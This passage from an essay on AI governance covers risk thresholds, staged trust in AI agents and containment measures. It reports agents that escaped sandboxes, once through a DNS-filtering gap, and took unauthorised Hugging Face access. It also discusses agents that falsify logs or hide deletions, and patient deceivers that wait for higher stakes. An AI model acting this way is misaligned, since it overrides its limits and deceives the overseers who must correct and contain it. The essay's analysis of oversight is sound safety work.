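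| xAI, since June 2026 | Judged risk | None for deception | xAI |
| OpenAI's tiers | Capability | None for deception | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's warning levels | Capability | None for deception | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's rating | Judged risk | None | Anthropic |
| Raman and colleagues' proxy | Capability | Recognises tests 60% of the time | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | Harm and incidents | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, but no probability | Developer |
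| EU code of practice | Judged risk | Left to the developer | Developer |

### Reasons for avoiding numbers

Developers have some good reasons not to state a probability. xAI says the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict, and in its earlier framework it added that realistic tests are hard to build. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, treats safety cases as something to work towards. OpenAI thinks they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

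Estimates of rare catastrophes also depend on debatable assumptions. Raman and colleagues warn that these estimates may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear threshold. American nuclear regulators had a similar worry when they declined to turn their safety goals into licensing standards. Lawmakers have another reason for caution, because a number written into a statute could stay in force after the test behind it is outdated. Developers who set their own thresholds can update them as the science improves.

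A numerical limit can also become a target in training. When xAI trains a model, it uses a language model to judge how severe the trained model's bad behaviour is and lowers the trained model's reward accordingly, sometimes in settings built to provoke that behaviour. If those settings resemble the benchmark, the trained model's score could improve more than its honesty elsewhere.

These are strong reasons not to claim that a model has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. No feasible amount of testing could support that claim for most systems. They are weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model that misreports its own actions in more than one in 100 staged tasks, and have an outside organisation choose the tasks. By the rule of three, about 300 independent tasks without a false report would be enough. Outsiders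 could then check whether the developer had kept its promise, though the result would not measure the chance of catastrophe. A developer that prefers ratings could at least say what range of probabilities it means by "low".

The law may discourage companies from promising specific limits on dishonesty. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 and then released a model that lied 60% of the time, it would clearly have broken its promise. It would be much harder to fine a company that had promised to use its overall judgement. xAI dropped its numerical limit six months after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have been the reason.

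### Developers as their own judges

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" but included no method for measuring them.

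The scores measure what companies promise on paper, not what they do, and several frameworks have changed since they were scored. The scoring also relied on the researchers' judgement, and its criteria were based on SaferAI's earlier ideas about what a framework should contain.

Still, immature science can't explain all of the low scores. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between that combined best practice and the median was widest for governance (75% against 20%), where companies can borrow ways of organising independent oversight from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry.

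A developer can have several layers of review and still judge itself, as OpenAI does. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. These layers may catch mistakes, but everyone involved holds a position at the company whose product they are reviewing. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed firmly rejected letting AI companies set the limits alone.

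Competition makes self-restraint harder. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each further step. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and says its own pause in training hurt its competitive position. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not settled the threshold or how to pass it.

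Shared limits would put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage, but someone outside the companies would still have to check who had met them. Illinois's audits are a step toward such outside checks. How much they achieve will depend on what developers commit to, because an auditor can easily check whether a developer withheld every model that failed a specified test, but can hardly check whether it kept a promise to weigh all the evidence.

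## Extending trust in stages and withdrawing it

A company doesn't have to decide once and for all how far to trust an AI agent. It can let the agent edit test files for a few months, give it access to customer records if the work holds up, and take that access away after a false report. At each stage, the company can estimate what it is risking:

expected loss = chance of undetected deception × harm that the agent's authority allows.

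Suppose the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of deceiving the company during a year, and its access limits the harm to $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000. If the agent could do $10 billion of harm, the chance would have to be 1 in a million to keep the expected loss the same.

| Harm the authority allows | Chance of undetected deception that costs $10,000 on average |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 100 |
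| $100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1 million |

Under the rule of three, supporting a chance 10,000 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many clean trials, so it is usually cheaper for the company to reduce the harm. It can keep backups that the agent cannot reach, or delay irreversible commands for a day so somebody can cancel them. The $10,000 rule is too lenient for the largest losses, because other people would bear most of a $10 billion loss.

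A cap on harm has to cover every copy of the agent, because copies can fail together, and 10,000 losses of $1 million add up to $10 billion. The cap also has to hold when the agent tries to get past it. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them, and OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

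### How people earn authority

Governments and professions have long required more evidence of trustworthiness before granting more authority. The United States bases its three levels of security clearance on how much a leak could harm national security, from damage at the Confidential level to "exceptionally grave damage" at Top Secret. Applicants for Top Secret clearance face the most thorough investigation, and those who pass still see only the information their work requires.

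During probation, an employer can watch a new worker and easily end the arrangement. British doctors spend their first year after medical school with provisional registration, which lets them work only in approved, supervised posts. Once fully registered, they still have to show periodically that they are fit to practise. A few powers are never given to one person alone, however long or well they have served. For example, two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile.

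These arrangements can fail against a patient deceiver. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The arrangements are also designed for giving authority to one person at a time, whereas a company that gives an AI agent more authority usually gives it to every copy. The company can recover some of the benefit of probation by giving new access to a few copies first.

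In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might err or fall under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. This approach is useful even if the company doesn't know why a model might go wrong, because restricted access and a working stop button help against honest mistakes as well as scheming.

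Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published the month before, concerns how the model itself should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, it puts human control above ability, autonomy and finishing the task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, which is the opposite of what the agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code gives testers specific rules to check, but a scheming model might obey them only when it expected someone to notice, so the code can't replace the outside controls that Nadella described.

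### From research to staff use to release

Developers used to run most of their safety tests just before public release. METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that such tests do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The attack on Hugging Face supported this objection, since it came mostly from a research model.

OpenAI now divides a model's life cycle into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage, as described in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

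| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | A much wider range of users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

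OpenAI isolates models most strictly during research because models at that stage have not finished their safety training. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than customers normally use, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from staff use.

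The move from research to staff use looks like the weakest step. During research, OpenAI assumes it cannot rely on alignment to prevent harm, but once staff start using the model, alignment becomes one of the main protections. The evidence used to justify that change comes largely from tests, which a deceptive model may recognise as tests. Records of staff use are better evidence, but OpenAI can collect them only after giving the model access to its systems.

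### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a search task in training, and OpenAI had meant to limit it to an offline copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot.

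OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the halt came after two and a half hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert had that priority, the halt came far later than this rule allowed.

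OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It explained that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That assumption had failed for every model behind the same filter, so OpenAI had good reason to stop more than the model that reached the internet. Monitors did detect the successful attempt, as the safety case had also assumed.

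OpenAI's conditions for resuming were to confirm that the gap was closed and to do more red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had added blocks in two independent layers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued after an earlier pause in August that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that nothing guarantees developers will give themselves that much time.

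OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If one reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if the Control Room goes down. This would not have made up for the slow deliberation in September, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. OpenAI also thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

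### What should restore authority

OpenAI's two conditions concerned the model's surroundings, so meeting them made escape harder but didn't make any model less inclined to try. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected run. It planned a new run with more alignment work instead, although the old run's reward system already penalised such escapes. OpenAI was right not to restart the old run, because an agent that has learned to look for gaps may find another after engineers close the first.

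The evidence required to restore an agent's authority should therefore depend on what caused the incident. If the agent deleted files because a command was ambiguous, a clearer command and some new tests may be enough. If it deleted them and then hid the fact, its developer needs evidence that it has stopped hiding things. Training that punishes the discovered lie could teach it to hide things better, so fresh tests unlike any used in that training would be more informative. Apologies or promises from the agent would add almost no evidence, although people in experiments sometimes respond to them.

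Deception also casts doubt on the agent's earlier record, because some of the trials that looked clean may contain lies that nobody noticed. The developer should therefore review the old records first, rather than only asking for more clean trials as it would after an honest mistake. Anthropic did something like this between July and August 2026, when it reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three escapes. According to 北京商报, the two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

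Developers can also restore a model's authority in stages. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then considered each kind of work separately and gave priority to safety research. OpenAI reports that these measures were very expensive and caused long delays, and estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

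In each of these cases, the developer decided when its own evidence was good enough. Outsiders are starting to have a larger role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Courts may become involved too. EconoTimes also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 alleged escapes from testing environments and asked the court to require safeguards.

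### Whether a new version inherits the old one's record

A developer that replaces its model every few months has to decide how much the old model's record should count towards trusting the new one. The two may share most of their training data and methods, so the old record is some evidence of how the new model will behave. But OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post a proposed code change on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, so their clean records were partly due to a lack of persistence, which the next round of training removed.

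Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an update makes an agent disastrously deceptive. Even if the old version has a perfect record, the new one then has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being deceptive. Under the $10,000 rule, the new version should start with no more than $1 million of authority, however much its predecessor had. The old version's failures should still count against the new one. If the old version falsified logs, it is reasonable to suspect that the new one will too, until tests show otherwise.

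OpenAI partly follows this approach. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* has separate sections on staff use and on dangerous capabilities. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that OpenAI must revise a model's safety report if further training changes the model's abilities or if new connections to other systems increase the risk. A customer can be stricter and keep a well-tested older version for its most sensitive work, but it gives up some ability by doing so and can use the old version only while the developer keeps it available.

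### A system that waits for higher stakes

The main objection to extending trust in stages is that a system may behave well until it has enough to gain. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent is honest, a 9% chance that it deceives carelessly, and a 1% chance that it is patient and will deceive only when it can do billions of dollars of harm. A long clean record at low stakes can practically rule out careless deception, which raises the chance of a patient deceiver to 1 in 91. If the company then grants the agent $10 billion of authority, its expected loss is about $110 million, and more low-stakes tasks will not reduce it.

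Raising authority in small steps reduces the harm that some patient systems can do. Suppose an agent deceives as soon as it can do $30 million of harm, and the company first limits the possible harm to $1 million. The agent will reveal itself at $32 million if the company doubles the limit each time, but at $100 million if the company raises it tenfold. An agent that looks further ahead may hold back at every step. If the next stage would bring it ten times the gain, it gains more on average by waiting unless its chance of getting there is below 1 in 10. Replacing models frequently makes waiting less attractive, unless the agent also cares about what its successors can achieve.

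In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people can study and correct an AI's failures only before it can overpower humanity. After that, one failure kills everyone. Safety methods therefore have to work after that point, although all the evidence for them comes from before it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly cannot repair after launch. Their argument does not require the AI to be lying earlier on. Training may give it preferences that lead to good behaviour only while its options are limited, much as a taste for sweet food served people well before they could manufacture sweets. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

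Gradualists reply that early evidence is more useful than this. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, answers an earlier statement of Yudkowsky's case. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argues that people can learn from experiments and failures before it. The incidents of 2026 give him some support, since the damage was limited when OpenAI's models got out, and the company changed how it trains and contains them. If abilities grow slowly enough, each version will differ only a little from one that people have already studied.

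Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers learn little from closing a gap in DNS filtering about a system able to find gaps that no engineer has thought of. The second escape came less than three months after the first, despite the new safeguards, which also suggests that developers are not learning as fast as their models improve. But this objection doesn't rule out every use of staged trust. At the software company, backups and limited access can limit the loss even if the agent has been waiting for years to cause harm. The objection is much stronger where only the agent's honesty limits the loss. In those cases, a clean record at lower stakes should not be enough to justify extending more trust.

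### Limiting the damage when trust fails

The remaining way to lower the expected loss is to make society better able to withstand a failure. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence.

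If tested backups and quick repairs reduced the worst loss from $10 billion to $100 million, the company could accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of deception instead of 1 in a million, with the same expected loss. Its expected loss from the possibly patient agent would fall from about $110 million to $1.1 million, even though it had learned nothing more about the agent. The same measures would help against a human criminal or a faulty update, so they are worth having even for people who doubt that AI systems will scheme.

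OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for something similar in cybersecurity. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control, and to deal with old problems such as weak access controls and underfunded recovery. It describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can help people find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI sells AI for this work, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal, but attackers already exploit these flaws.

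Resilience helps less against the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because a society cannot recover from extinction. Resilience may also come to depend on the systems it is supposed to guard against. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a company lets its agent manage the backups, the agent can destroy both the original records and the copies, so the company should count the loss of both as harm that the agent's authority allows.
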